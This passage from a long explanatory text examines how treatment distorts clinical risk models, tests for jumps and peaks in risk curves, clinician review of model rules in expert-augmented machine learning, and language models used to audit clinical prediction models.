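Lengerich and colleagues simulated eight situations like this. They combined strict or loose use of a threshold with four kinds of treatment benefit: flattening the risk, capping it, lowering the blood level itself, or reducing risk by a constant amount. All the distortions that appeared were jumps or changes of direction.

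A smooth risk curve does not prove that a model has learned untreated risk, because well-timed treatment can hide that risk and still leave the curve smooth. If doctors in the example start dialysis at a creatinine of 2.4 mg/dL, observed risk rises to 12% and stays there. A model would still predict 12% for a patient with a creatinine of 6 mg/dL, whose untreated risk is 30%, and the search would not detect the error.

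### The test for a jump

Because the risk curves come from decision trees, each one is a series of flat steps. Call the points where it changes level *thresholds*. To test threshold tⱼ, the search replaces the curve between the two neighbouring thresholds with a straight line:

straightened curve at x = yⱼ₋₁ + (x − tⱼ₋₁) / (tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ₋₁) × (yⱼ₊₁ − yⱼ₋₁)

Here yⱼ₋₁ and yⱼ₊₁ are the heights of the curve at the two neighbours. The rest of the curve stays as it was. The search then compares how well the two versions fit the patients' outcomes:

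T = log likelihood with the jump − log likelihood with the straight line

The log likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the observed deaths and survivals. A positive T favours the jump. Suppose the curve jumps at a urea level of 40 and the neighbouring thresholds are 38 and 42. The straightened curve rises steadily from 38 to 42, so it gives a patient at 39 a higher risk than a patient at 38. If patients at 39 died no more often than patients at 38, the jump fits better. Only patients between 38 and 42 affect the result, so the test is weak where there are few patients.

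The paper also gives a shortcut for T, which adds the difference in log odds between the two curves for each patient who died and subtracts it for each survivor. As printed, this formula is not the log likelihood of a logistic model. When most patients survive, it favours whichever curve is lower. Anyone reusing the method should calculate the two likelihoods directly.

### The test for a peak

For peaks, the search calculates the slope of the curve around each threshold:

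slope = (yⱼ₊₁ − yⱼ₋₁) / (tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ₋₁)

It drops slopes of zero and keeps only the signs of the rest. *Changepoint detection*, a statistical method for finding where a sequence changes its behaviour, then estimates how likely the curve is to change direction at each threshold. In the table above, the signs of the slopes between rows are plus, plus, minus, minus, so the change comes at 4 mg/dL. The method ignores the size of the slopes, so a shallow decline can count as much as a steep one, and a reader still has to check how far the curve falls.

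The search flags peaks but not valleys, because a valley is usually the healthy range. For example, too little and too much sodium are both dangerous, so risk should be lowest in the middle. The creatinine curve in the pneumonia data has a valley at a normal level of about 1 mg/dL and a peak at an abnormal level of about 3.5 mg/dL. Ignoring valleys avoids many false alarms, but it would miss a valley that treatment had created. The search also cannot detect the asthma effect, because a yes-or-no characteristic has no peak.

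To guard against noise, Lengerich and colleagues used *bootstrap resampling*, which repeatedly draws a new set of patients at random from the data, repeating some and leaving out others, and fits the model again. They did this 100 times instead of the software's usual 10. If a peak depends on a few unusual patients, it will change or disappear between fits, and the confidence interval will be wide. Resampling cannot explain why a stable peak is there.

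A threshold found in patient data may not be real. Giannoni, Baruah and colleagues (2014), in *Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist?*, simulated 1,500 patients whose yearly risk of death rose smoothly from almost zero to 15%. The usual methods for choosing a cut-off always found a "most significant" threshold, generally near the average patient, although the simulated risk had no step. The jump test is more demanding because it compares each step with a slope, but a curve built from trees will always contain some steps to test.

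### What the search found

In the pneumonia data, the risk linked to blood urea nitrogen rose quickly between 30 and 40 mg/dL and then stayed about level until 80. The pattern at 40 was sharper in men, and Lengerich and colleagues suggest that doctors may have applied a threshold more strictly to them. Risk also rose abruptly when systolic blood pressure fell below 80. The risk of death fell when creatinine was above 5 mg/dL.

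Some of these patterns changed across the three releases of the intensive care records. In the oldest release, risk rose sharply between urea levels of 20 and 35, but in the newest, urea had little effect. Jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 also became less pronounced, while one at 80 remained in all three releases. Lengerich and colleagues attribute the change in urea's effect to better treatment and to doctors' use of urea in combination with other measurements.

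The sodium pattern did not weaken across the three releases. In each, risk was low in the healthy range of 135 to 145 milliequivalents per litre (mEq/L), rose above it, and fell beyond 150. Patients above 155 had a lower predicted risk than patients at 145. The creatinine pattern grew stronger between MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. In MIMIC-IV, risk was highest at 3 to 5 mg/dL and fell sharply above that. By contrast, APACHE II, a standard score of illness severity in intensive care, assigns more risk as creatinine rises and never less.

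The researchers then checked which treatments patients in MIMIC-IV had received. Above a sodium level of 150, doctors gave more water and electrolyte solutions. Use of continuous dialysis, which runs slowly around the clock, rose sharply at a creatinine level of 3 and again at 6. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that aggressive treatment made the sickest patients safer than moderately ill ones, and that more patients with lower creatinine might benefit from the same care.

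### What a triage model would do with these curves

A hospital that ranked patients by predicted risk would put a patient with a sodium of 157 behind an otherwise identical patient at 147. In the invented dialysis example, such a ranking would lead to more deaths. Suppose two patients need the only free machine, one with a creatinine of 4 and the other with a creatinine of 6. The model predicts risks of 16% and 12%, respectively, so the first patient gets the machine. That patient's risk falls from 20% to 12%, but the other patient's risk without dialysis is 30%. Treating the second patient instead would leave risks of 20% and 12%. Across 100 such pairs, following the model would lead to 42 deaths instead of 32.

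Software that recommends treatments could make a worse mistake. Lengerich and colleagues warn that it might aim for very high creatinine, and advise doctors to withhold treatment that lowers it or even to give treatment that raises it. They also argue that any accurate model trained on these records, even one that nobody can interpret, has learned the sodium pattern.

### Is treatment the reason for the creatinine peak?

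The matching treatment records are weaker evidence than they look, because doctors give dialysis for kidney failure and water for high sodium. Both treatments would become more common at higher levels even if they saved nobody. Dialysis use also only partly matches the fall in risk. Its second rise, at 6 mg/dL, fits the fall, but its first is at 3 mg/dL, where the range of highest risk begins.

If unequal access to dialysis caused the peak, the pattern should weaken among patients who all received it. *Association between predialysis creatinine and mortality in acute kidney injury patients* found the same reversal in such a group. In an analysis that also adjusted for body mass index, patients with a creatinine below 4 mg/dL had 77% higher odds of dying than those above it. They also had worse organ failure outside the kidneys, with a median score of 10 compared with 7. Patients who need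 dialysis at a low creatinine often need it for another serious reason, such as excess fluid, so this group is not typical of everyone with moderate creatinine. Still, the result suggests that differences between the patients account for some of the peak.

One such difference is muscle, which produces creatinine, so a frail patient with failing kidneys may never have a very high creatinine level. *The effects of muscle mass and quality on mortality of patients* covered 2,200 people on continuous dialysis and found that those with more muscle for their body mass index were less likely to die. *Fluid balance-adjusted creatinine at initiation of continuous venovenous hemofiltration and mortality* found that low creatinine, once corrected for fluid dilution, predicted death even after adjustment for age, weight and race. But those are crude measures of muscle, so muscle could still explain the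 result.

People on long-term dialysis may also lower the right-hand end of the curve, because their creatinine can be very high even when they have no new crisis. According to Chan and Ostermann (2013), in *Outcomes of Chronic Hemodialysis Patients in the Intensive Care Unit*, long-term dialysis patients do better in intensive care than patients who need dialysis for a sudden kidney injury. But *Factors associated with poor outcomes of continuous renal replacement therapy* found similar hospital death rates in the two groups when all the patients were ill enough to need continuous dialysis. Lengerich and colleagues do not describe separating long-term dialysis patients from the rest, which would be a direct way to test their explanation. The standard intensive care scores also do not account for baseline kidney function, according to a *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Intensive Care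 Unit Scoring Systems' Performance*, which covered 12 studies and 578,027 patients. The scores were consistently worse at ranking long-term dialysis patients by risk than at ranking intensive care patients in general.

Creatinine takes days to climb after the kidneys fail, so patients who die on the first day never reach 6 mg/dL and are missing from the high end of the risk curve. Very high levels are also uncommon, which makes that end of the curve uncertain. In *Trajectory models of serum creatinine and 28-day mortality in critically ill patients*, a study of people with sepsis and diabetes, risk rose between 1.5 and 3 mg/dL and then levelled off, with a wide confidence interval that the researchers thought might reflect small numbers.

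Randomised trials have tested something close to the paper's suggestion of wider dialysis. *Accelerated versus standard initiation of renal replacement therapy for critically ill patients* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) combined ten trials with 4,753 patients with acute kidney injury. Of those who started dialysis early, 45.5% died, compared with 46.6% of those who started at the standard time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Early treatment did appear to save lives in the six trials that used only continuous dialysis, the type Lengerich and colleagues discuss. But those trials had only 630 patients in total, and Pan and colleagues warn that the evidence is inconsistent and open to bias. The trials also assigned patients to early or late treatment rather than to a particular creatinine level. More patients might benefit from continuous dialysis, but these trials provide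 little support for using it more widely.

*Determinants of renal recovery and mortality inpatients undergoing continuous renal replacement therapy* followed 157 patients and also found that those with higher creatinine at the start of dialysis were more likely to survive. It therefore suggested that starting dialysis late rather than early might be an advantage.

### Is treatment the reason for the sodium peak?

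A much larger set of records only partly reproduces the sodium pattern. Armengol de la Hoz, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Altered consciousness mediates the effect of hypernatremia, but not hyponatremia, on mortality*, studied 195,568 patients in American intensive care units. Before adjustment, 18.9% of those with a sodium level of 145 to 150 mEq/L died, and 21.7% of those at 150 or above. After adjustment for other signs of illness, their odds of dying were 1.89 and 1.86 times those of patients in the lower part of the healthy range. Risk therefore levelled off but did not clearly fall. Only 2,067 patients were in the top group, and combining them could hide a fall in risk above 155 mEq/L. In Britain, Hanley and Morgan (2017), in *Dysnatraemia and its impact on mortality on admission to intensive care*, reviewed 10,311 patients and found that deaths appeared to increase with the severity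 of high sodium.

The American study also suggests an explanation that does not involve treatment. Patients with very high sodium are often barely conscious, either because high sodium affects the brain or because an unconscious person cannot drink. Armengol de la Hoz and colleagues divided the effect of sodium on death into a part that acts through reduced consciousness and a part that does not. The total effect was 0.04 in both high-sodium groups, but the part that did not act through consciousness was 0.04 in the lower group and 0.02 in the top group. A model with a separate curve for consciousness could therefore show the risk from sodium falling at the highest levels even if treatment had no effect, because the consciousness curve would include part of that risk.

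As with asthma, the right repair depends on the cause. If treatment saved the patients with the most extreme results, developers can force the curve to keep rising, so that the model does not assign low risk to patients who survived because of good care. If those patients are more muscular or have been on dialysis for years, their lower risk is partly genuine, and adding muscle mass or dialysis history to the model would be better than changing the creatinine curve. If consciousness explains the fall in the sodium curve, the curve needs no repair as long as people read it together with the one for consciousness.

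### Language models as readers of risk curves

The two automated tests find only the shapes that their designers chose. A language model trained on medical writing could in principle detect any conflict with medical knowledge. Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*. They wrote out each risk curve as a list of ranges and values, and gave GPT-4 one curve at a time because the whole pneumonia model was too long for it.

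GPT-4 read 64 of 75 values correctly and found the largest jump in 27 of 31 curves. It recognised 11 of the 12 curves that moved in only one direction, but misclassified 9 of 50 others as doing so, most of them near misses. The older GPT-3.5 could hardly do these tasks and read only 3 of the 75 values correctly. When Bordt and colleagues asked GPT-4 about creatinine in the pneumonia model, it flagged the fall in risk above 5 mg/dL and suggested two possible causes, too few patients and more aggressive treatment. A clinician rated the answer accurate and potentially useful.

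Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, had reported similar successes, including spotting the drop in risk at very high sodium. GPT-4 also pointed out impossible negative values for albumin, a blood protein. But it flagged the fall in risk with rising blood pressure as surprising, although low blood pressure is a well-known danger sign in severe infection. GPT-3.5 listed five "surprises" in a pneumonia model it had not been shown.

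The 2023 paper also accepts an incorrect answer from GPT-4. When asked for the average risk of an 82-year-old, GPT-4 converted the age curve's score of 0.29 directly into a probability and answered 57.2%. It had left out the model's starting point of about −2.1. Adding it gives a risk of about 14%.

Newer models can run their own calculations and no longer need a readable curve. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained neural networks on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. In one network's training data, they hid many deaths among older women who farmed, to imitate patients whose families take them home to die. With a calculator, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the affected group in all six attempts. It did as well when it could only request predictions as when it could see the network's weights.

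*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) made the test harder and used real patients from the International Stroke Trial. Liu and Yang trained eight models to predict death or disability, then made 24 copies with one planted flaw each. Some copies predicted too little risk for a particular group, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others had an abrupt step at an arbitrary point. GPT-6 Astra examined every model three times, using only the model's predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts and listed it first in 68 of those.

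In all three attempts, it missed only the smallest reversal, which turned a rise of 0.29 in log odds into an equal fall. The asthma effect in the pneumonia data was even smaller. Liu and Yang's instructions also listed the three kinds of flaw to look for, and none of the planted flaws was a peak like those for creatinine and sodium.

False alarms were common. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of those that failed described real steps in the models that were too small to pass, but 15% of the 1,089 described something the program could not find in the model. GPT-6 Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 attempts on models with no planted flaw. It also listed 601 unexpected relationships in those models. Only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% for randomly chosen pairs of characteristics.

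An ordinary program found all 24 planted flaws, but the people who wrote it knew what kinds of flaw to expect and gave it a list of established risk factors. Liu and Yang recommend that a language model suggest possible flaws and a program test each one on the treatment model before a person reviews it.

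## Clinicians asked to judge what a model has learned

In the cases so far, the people reading a model knew what it had learned before they judged it. People can often find a reason for a result they already know, as five of the seven data scientists who tried GAM Changer did for a result about borrowers with little debt. In *Expert-augmented machine learning*, clinicians estimate the risk for a group of patients before they see what the model has learned, and researchers then compare those estimates with the data. Large differences point to parts of the model that need investigation or should count for less.

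### Turning a model into questions

Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues tried this in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2019) with a model that predicted death in hospital from 17 characteristics, such as age, heart rate and blood pressure. Their 24,508 cases came from MIMIC-II, the oldest of the three Boston releases that Lengerich and colleagues used.

Clinicians cannot review 24,508 patients one by one, so the team turned the model into short rules. They began with *gradient boosting*, which builds small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Each path from the top of a tree to an end becomes a rule, such as "over 75, with systolic blood pressure under 80 and a coma score under 10". A patient fits a rule only if they meet all its conditions. This produced about 2,000 rules.

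A *sparse regression* then gave each rule a weight:

log odds of death = c₀ + c₁r₁ + c₂r₂ + …

Here r₁ is 1 if the patient meets the first rule and 0 otherwise, and c₁ is that rule's weight. The program fits the weights to the outcomes but penalizes the size of each one, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. Only 126 rules kept a nonzero weight. The model's accuracy on deaths and its accuracy on survivors averaged 74.4%, compared with 67.3% for a random forest.

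Fifteen hospital and intensive care clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco, then rated the 126 rules on a website. For each rule, they saw the typical values and ranges in the subgroup next to those for all patients. They chose one of five answers, from "highly decrease" to "highly increase", without seeing how many patients had died.

The team ranked the rules twice, each time from lowest risk to highest, and subtracted one rank from the other:

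ranking gap = rank by actual death rate − rank by clinicians' average rating

A negative gap means the clinicians thought the group was in more danger than the records suggest. The two rankings mostly agreed. When the team sorted the rules into five bins by the clinicians' ratings, the average death rate rose from each bin to the next.

### One rule, step by step

One rule described patients with a heart rate of at least 93, a blood urea nitrogen of at most 23, fairly good blood oxygen and a Glasgow Coma Scale score of 8 or below. The scale runs from 3 (no response) to 15 (fully alert). The rule's ranking gap was −43. For example, if the clinicians had ranked it 100th of 126, it would have ranked 57th by death rate.

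Researchers can look for the cause of such a gap, which in this case was an error in the database. They can also fit the model again with a larger penalty on the rule. One version of the penalty is:

penalty = λ × (1 + γ × |gap| / (s + 4 × s_max)) × c²

Here s is the standard deviation of the clinicians' ratings for the rule, s_max is the largest standard deviation for any rule, and the researchers choose λ and γ. If s is 0.5 and s_max is 1, the fraction is 43 / 4.5, or about 9.6. With γ at 0.1, the penalty is then about twice that for a rule with no gap. A gap counts for slightly less when the clinicians disagreed with one another. If s were 1, the fraction would fall from 9.6 to 8.6. A cruder version of the method deletes every rule whose gap is above some limit.

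Either way, the clinicians can weaken a rule but cannot reverse it. If a rule made asthma look protective, the method would move the rule's weight towards zero, and somebody would still have to edit the model by hand to make asthma raise the predicted risk.

The method also compares the ratings with the death rate in each subgroup, not with the rule's weight. Many patients meet several rules at once, so the weights depend on one another. A rule that describes an obviously high-risk group can still have a weight that lowers the predicted risk, and the ranking gap would not reveal this.

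### Two errors in the database

The coma rule led the team to examine *intubated* patients, who have a breathing tube in the windpipe. Staff often cannot assess how responsive these patients are, and the people who maintain the database confirmed that MIMIC-II gave them the lowest possible coma score. Using the later release, MIMIC-III, the team could work out who had been intubated. Of the 1,236 patients with a coma score below 8 and no tube, 28% died, compared with 19% of the 6,493 intubated patients. If all the intubated patients were given the lowest score, the two groups combined would have a death rate of about 20%, and a very low coma score would look much less dangerous than it is.

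The second error involved the *oxygen ratio*, which compares the oxygen in a patient's arterial blood with the oxygen in the air they breathe. A high ratio is a sign of healthy lungs, so the clinicians rated rules that required a high ratio as low risk. These rules ranked higher by death rate.

The ratio was missing for 54% of patients, and the researchers had replaced the missing values with the average, 332.6. Two of the model's rules selected patients with ratios above about 337 and 342, just over that average. Everyone in those groups therefore had a real measurement, and about 60% of patients with a measurement were intubated, compared with about 6% of those without one. Among patients with ratios above 337, 13% of those who were intubated died, compared with 4.6% of those who were not. The clinicians were right about what a high ratio means for the lungs, but the model was using it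 as a sign of intubation.

Intubation thus made a low coma score look too safe and a high oxygen ratio look too dangerous, although intubation was not among the 17 characteristics. The team could predict who was intubated from the other characteristics with 97% accuracy, so a treatment can still influence the model when it is left out of the data. Gennatas and colleagues say that the coma-score problem had rarely been mentioned, although the database has more than ten thousand citations. They credit Rich Caruana and Sarah Tan, who had found the problem with the missing oxygen ratios in separate work, with pointing it out to them.

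### Where the clinicians seem to have been wrong

Some of the largest gaps appear to come from the clinicians' mistakes. The clinicians rated groups with high blood urea nitrogen or high bilirubin, a sign of liver trouble, as safer than the death rates indicated, although earlier research had linked both to death.

The clinicians also seem to have overestimated the danger of old age. Two rules, with gaps of −48 and −44, described patients aged about 74 and over who were alert and had no sign of kidney trouble. Gennatas and colleagues conclude that being over 80 does not by itself raise the risk of death in intensive care if the patient's other measurements are good. They suggest studying whether this misjudgement affects treatment.

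The clinicians may not have been as wrong as this suggests. In both rules, the median oxygen ratio is 332.6, the value filled in for missing measurements, so many of these older patients probably had no measurement and no breathing tube. The clinicians could not have known this, because they saw what looked like an ordinary oxygen ratio. Doctors may also admit only the stronger patients over 80 to intensive care. The low death rate would then be real for the people in the database but a poor guide to the risk of an 80-year-old who was not admitted.

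A ranking gap shows that the clinicians' judgment conflicts with the records, but finding out which is wrong takes further work. For the coma score, the team had to contact the database's maintainers and reconstruct the missing treatment from another release.

### Does the model improve?

Gennatas and colleagues tested whether the ratings improved predictions by deleting rules in order of disagreement, largest first. This made the model less accurate on held-out MIMIC-II patients. Those patients' records contained the same errors as the training data, so rules based on the errors still worked.

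On two other datasets, however, deleting the rules with the largest gaps improved accuracy. One dataset contained the same patients after the database's maintainers had rebuilt many of the values. The other contained new patients treated between 2008 and 2012, after the hospital had changed its record software. But when the team kept only the 53 rules on which clinicians and data agreed most closely, accuracy fell again, so many of the rules that clinicians only partly agreed with were evidently useful.

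The ratings also meant the model needed less data. When it used only the rules with better agreement, its accuracy levelled off at about 400 training patients instead of 800. This advantage disappeared when the team both trained and tested the model on the rebuilt data, which suggests that much of the benefit came from avoiding patterns that had changed between the two releases.

These tests do not show that clinicians removed distortions caused by treatment. Deleting a rule that reflects effective care makes predictions worse while that care continues, so a gain on later data can show only the benefit of deleting rules that no longer hold.

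The researchers also have to decide how much weight to give the clinicians' judgments. If they tune this weight on enough held-out patients from the same database, the best setting will be zero. Gennatas and colleagues therefore call for choosing it on a separate set of patients, ideally from another hospital.

### A second test, in children's intensive care

Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, applied the method to 1,092 children on ventilators. The model predicted whether a child would be off the ventilator 12 hours later and would not need a new breathing tube in the following two days. The researchers trained it in one children's unit and tested it there and in a second unit that belongs to the same health system and uses the same brand of record software.

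The regression kept 46 rules. Twenty-five clinicians, including senior doctors, trainees, nurses and respiratory therapists, rated them, and their ratings broadly matched the data. The table shows the AUC of the model with different amounts of clinician input.

| Version of the model | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| No clinician input | 0.817 | 0.791 |
| Larger penalty for larger gaps | 0.812 | 0.796 |
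| 1 rule deleted | 0.814 | 0.797 |
| 3 rules deleted | 0.814 | 0.799 |
| 7 rules deleted | 0.810 | 0.797 |
| 11 rules deleted | 0.808 | 0.796 |

The best of the seven versions gained about 0.007 in the second unit, before rounding. Out of 1,000 pairs of time points, each with one followed by successful removal of the tube and one not, the model would put about seven more pairs in the right order. The gain is statistically significant, but Digitale and colleagues say it is unlikely to matter clinically. They also had no third group of patients for choosing among the versions. They suggest the two units' patients may have been too similar for the method to show much benefit.

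The rule with the largest gap described children who had been intubated for only 12 hours and were less sedated than average. No such child came off the ventilator successfully in the training data, so the rule ranked lowest of the 46, while the experts ranked it 43rd from the bottom. The researchers suspect that the experts misread it. A child whom doctors consider ready after 12 hours probably has healthy lungs, but the rule meant only that 12 hours had passed, and most children need the ventilator for days. The training data may also have been misleading, because the success rate in this group was well above zero in both sets of test patients.

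A deeper problem is that the study's model mostly predicts when clinicians will decide to remove the breathing tube, as the researchers acknowledge. A child who stays on the ventilator counts as unsuccessful even if they could have breathed alone, so the experts were largely predicting their colleagues' decisions. If doctors in both units tend to wait too long, the experts' predictions will match the data and the ranking gap will be small.

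### Experts who rewrite the rules

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, gave clinicians more control over the model. Their system monitors heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen second by second, and warns of a dangerous drop in blood pressure or oxygen within the next three hours. They trained it on 1,702 patients in Guangzhou, China. A random forest produced 3,198 rules, and a sparse regression reduced these to 389.

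Three experts scored each rule from 1 to 3 for plausibility. The researchers dropped a rule if its average score was 1 and it was among the least accurate third, so an implausible but accurate rule could stay. This cannot be the whole procedure, because it would remove at most about 130 of the 389 rules, and the final system has only 180. The researchers also mention dropping rules in which the same vital sign rose and fell at once.

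A panel of 15 experts then revised the 180 rules. For each rule, they saw the patients who had triggered it and those patients' vital signs over the previous three hours. They could change a rule's conditions or add new ones, and the majority decided when they disagreed.

The researchers measured the results with the F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of events the system catches. On held-out patients from Guangzhou, the score was 0.48 for the random forest, 0.52 after the regression and 0.56 after the expert stages. But a program searched again for the best thresholds after the experts had finished, so the rise from 0.52 to 0.56 is not due to the experts alone.

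On Boston patients, the final system scored 0.53 and the random forest at most 0.48. The system caught 1,045 of 2,529 events, with a median warning of 20 minutes. When tuned for the best F1 score, the random forest caught 1,109 events with a median warning of 40 minutes, but it raised more false alarms. Wang, Gu and colleagues suggest that the experts' rules were conservative. *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients* similarly reports that a condition experts added to one learned rule made its alerts more often correct but caused it to miss more events.

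Clinical experts also helped to decide what counted as an event. In the Boston data, they counted 694 circulatory and 208 respiratory episodes with no recorded treatment as events, because they judged that treatment would have been appropriate. If the experts who labelled events and the experts who revised rules shared a mistaken belief about which patterns are dangerous, rules based on that belief would appear accurate in the test. When early treatment prevented a patient's decline, the data contained no event, so a correct warning could count as a false alarm.

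### A specialist reviews a brain-injury model

*A hierarchical expert-guided machine learning framework for clinical decision support systems* (Farzaneh, Williamson and colleagues, 2021) describes a review closer to the way Caruana's team read their risk curves. The model predicted whether 831 people with moderate or severe brain injuries would be dead or severely disabled six months later. Nobody could read the boosted-tree model directly, so the researchers used *Shapley values*, which divide each prediction among the patient's characteristics.

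They first trained the model on 1,000 bootstrap resamples and kept the 21 of 62 characteristics whose effects were consistently in one direction. This test can wrongly remove a characteristic that is dangerous when either too high or too low. Potassium, for example, failed the test despite being among the model's most influential inputs, so the specialist never judged what the final model might have learned from it.

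A physician certified in neurology and neurocritical care then examined the remaining 21 effects and found three that contradicted clinical knowledge. Current substance abuse, gastrointestinal disease and a low platelet count, which makes bleeding more likely, all appeared to improve a patient's chances.

The team looked into the first of these and found that patients with substance abuse in their data were younger, had somewhat milder head injuries and were more often victims of assault. When the researchers marked every test patient as having substance abuse and changed nothing else, the predicted risk fell by 1.4 percentage points on average and by up to 4.2. They could not explain the other two effects, but suggested that such patients might receive more aggressive care.

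Farzaneh and colleagues removed all three characteristics and trained the model again. The AUC on test patients was 0.8094 with all 62 characteristics, 0.8046 with 21 and 0.8085 with the final 18. The specialist's deletions therefore did not visibly worsen performance, but the test set had only about 200 patients, too few to detect a small loss or gain. As Caruana and colleagues warned, retraining also allows the model to capture a deleted effect through related characteristics.

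### Clinical judgement in estimates of treatment effects

Clinicians find treatment-effect estimates harder to check because nobody can observe the same patient's outcome under both treatment options. In *An Approach for Combining Clinical Judgment with Machine Learning*, Moler-Zapata, Hutchings and colleagues (2024) asked clinicians the easier question of where to look for differences in treatment effect.

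The study compared emergency surgery for appendicitis with alternatives such as antibiotics or later surgery. It covered 24,312 adults in England with at least two long-term conditions, a group that trials often exclude. Only 16% of those who had emergency surgery were in the oldest age group, compared with 36% of the others, so a simple comparison would have been unfair. The researchers relied on some hospitals operating more readily than others. If patients do not choose hospitals for this reason, and a hospital's readiness to operate affects recovery only through the choice of treatment, then the researchers can estimate the effect of surgery from differences between hospitals, even when the records leave out how ill each patient was.

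Before the researchers estimated any effects, six senior clinicians rated 28 long-term conditions by how much each might influence the choice of treatment or its benefit. Nine conditions scored at least "medium", including heart failure, dementia and diabetes. The researchers included all nine in the model except stroke, which was too rare among the patients. They then used a sparse regression to select from the remaining conditions, and it added only one, hepatitis B, along with several combinations of conditions.

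On average, patients who avoided emergency surgery spent 4.6 more days alive and out of hospital over the next 90 days. The estimate was 21.2 more days for patients with both heart failure and kidney disease, and 10.4 fewer for those with both cancer and high blood pressure. Both subgroup estimates are very uncertain, and the true difference for the second group could easily be zero.

The clinicians then reviewed the results and found the main ones plausible, but they advised caution with others because the data did not record cancer stage or diabetes type. When the researchers repeated the analysis without the clinicians' choices, the subgroup estimates did not change. The clinicians made the analysis more relevant to their decisions, and perhaps easier to trust, but there is no sign that they corrected it. Moler-Zapata and colleagues add that the agreement between versions is not a formal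 test for bias. All six clinicians also co-authored the study, so other clinicians might have judged the results differently.

None of the six clinicians had to predict which treatment would do better in each group before seeing the answer. Such predictions would have given the study something like a ranking gap and a way to find surprises on either side.

### Blind and open review

In a blind review, clinicians give their judgments before they see what the model has learned. This prevents them from explaining away an odd result, and it can expose their own mistakes, as it may have done with bilirubin. An open review gives them more information. The brain-injury team could check whether patients with substance abuse were younger, and the Guangzhou experts could see the vital signs behind each alert. The two approaches can also be used in sequence, as Gennatas and colleagues did when they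 collected blind ratings and then investigated the largest gaps between those ratings and the model.

Blind ratings are hard to interpret when the question is ambiguous. The San Francisco clinicians rated how belonging to a group changes the risk of death, but the scale did not distinguish untreated risk from observed risk. Asked about asthma in pneumonia patients, a doctor thinking of untreated risk might answer "highly increase", and one thinking of observed risk might answer "moderately decrease". Both answers could be right, but the second would match the records, so the method would leave a dangerous rule unchanged. Researchers who want to find the effects of treatment would do better to ask about risk without treatment.

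### Disagreement and time

Experts often disagree about what is plausible. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), clinicians compared pairs of explanations of a model's predictions and chose the better one on three criteria. Their agreement on these criteria was 0.04, 0.18 and −0.06, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Part of the reason was that they used the "tie" option differently. On one criterion, one clinician called 45 of 50 pairs a tie and another called none. But even when two clinicians both chose a winner for quality of reasoning, they picked the same one only 68% of the time. The six clinicians in the appendicitis study agreed more closely, at 0.62 on a different scale, though they were rating familiar diseases and had discussed the task together.

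Averaging many ratings reduces the effect of one person's opinion. Digitale and colleagues also divided each ranking gap by the standard deviation of the ratings, which gave disagreement among the experts more weight than in the formula above. A gap of 6 places with nearly unanimous ratings therefore counted as much as a gap of 15 with divided ratings. This makes sense if unanimity reflects knowledge. But for the rule with the third-largest adjusted gap, the experts had mostly agreed on "no difference", an answer people may also choose when they have no opinion.

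Collecting the ratings takes little time or money. The San Francisco clinicians took 41 minutes on average, or about 20 seconds per rule, and received $100 each. Ratings in the children's study took a median of 20 minutes. Gennatas and colleagues think rating all 2,000 original rules might give better results, but at the same speed this would take each clinician about 11 hours. The amount of work needed to investigate the gaps is harder to predict. Quick ratings of written rules also cannot show how the same clinicians would respond to a recommendation at the bedside.

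### Errors that experts share

Averaging experts' judgments does not correct a mistake they all make. Digitale and colleagues warn that their method gives expert opinion the most weight when the experts agree, so a shared bias has the greatest influence. They included several professions, but repeating the analysis with only senior doctors left 8 of the 11 rules with the largest adjusted gaps unchanged. People who work in the same units may have learned the same habits, whatever their profession.

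In severe brain injury, a belief that doctors share can also shape the data. Farzaneh and colleagues note that most patients with severe brain injuries who survive the first emergency treatment die because doctors withdraw life support, and that even experienced specialists often expect worse outcomes than validated scores predict. If doctors believe that a finding means a hopeless outcome, they may withdraw treatment from patients who have it, and those patients then die. A model will learn that the finding is deadly, and a specialist will approve the effect because it matches what they were taught, so the ranking gap would be close to zero.

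Some researchers now use language models in place of some of the clinicians. In *Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026), a language model states the expected direction of each effect and a medical reason for it. The method keeps these statements separate from the statistical evidence until it writes the decision rules, which preserves some of the benefit of blind rating. *Concordance Plausibility Check for Intervention-Conditioned Human Digital Twins* (2026) proposes using a language model that clinicians have calibrated, with a person reviewing any case where its judgements conflict or change with the wording of the question. Language models could rate all 2,000 rules quickly. But they learn medicine largely from what clinicians have written, so they may repeat the profession's mistakes, and looking for conflicting judgements will not reveal an error that the language model and the clinicians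 share.

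## The AI Clinician's advice for treating sepsis

The AI Clinician is a treatment policy, so it recommends doses, unlike the models that clinicians reviewed in San Francisco and Guangzhou. It learned from health records how much fluid and vasopressor to give people with sepsis. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to its advice, calls it the most prominent system of its kind.

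Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Blood pressure often falls, so the organs receive too little blood. Besides antibiotics, doctors give intravenous fluids to refill the blood vessels and vasopressors to tighten them. Excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and high doses of vasopressors can harm the heart. Doctors do not agree on how much of each a particular patient needs.

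### How the system learned doses

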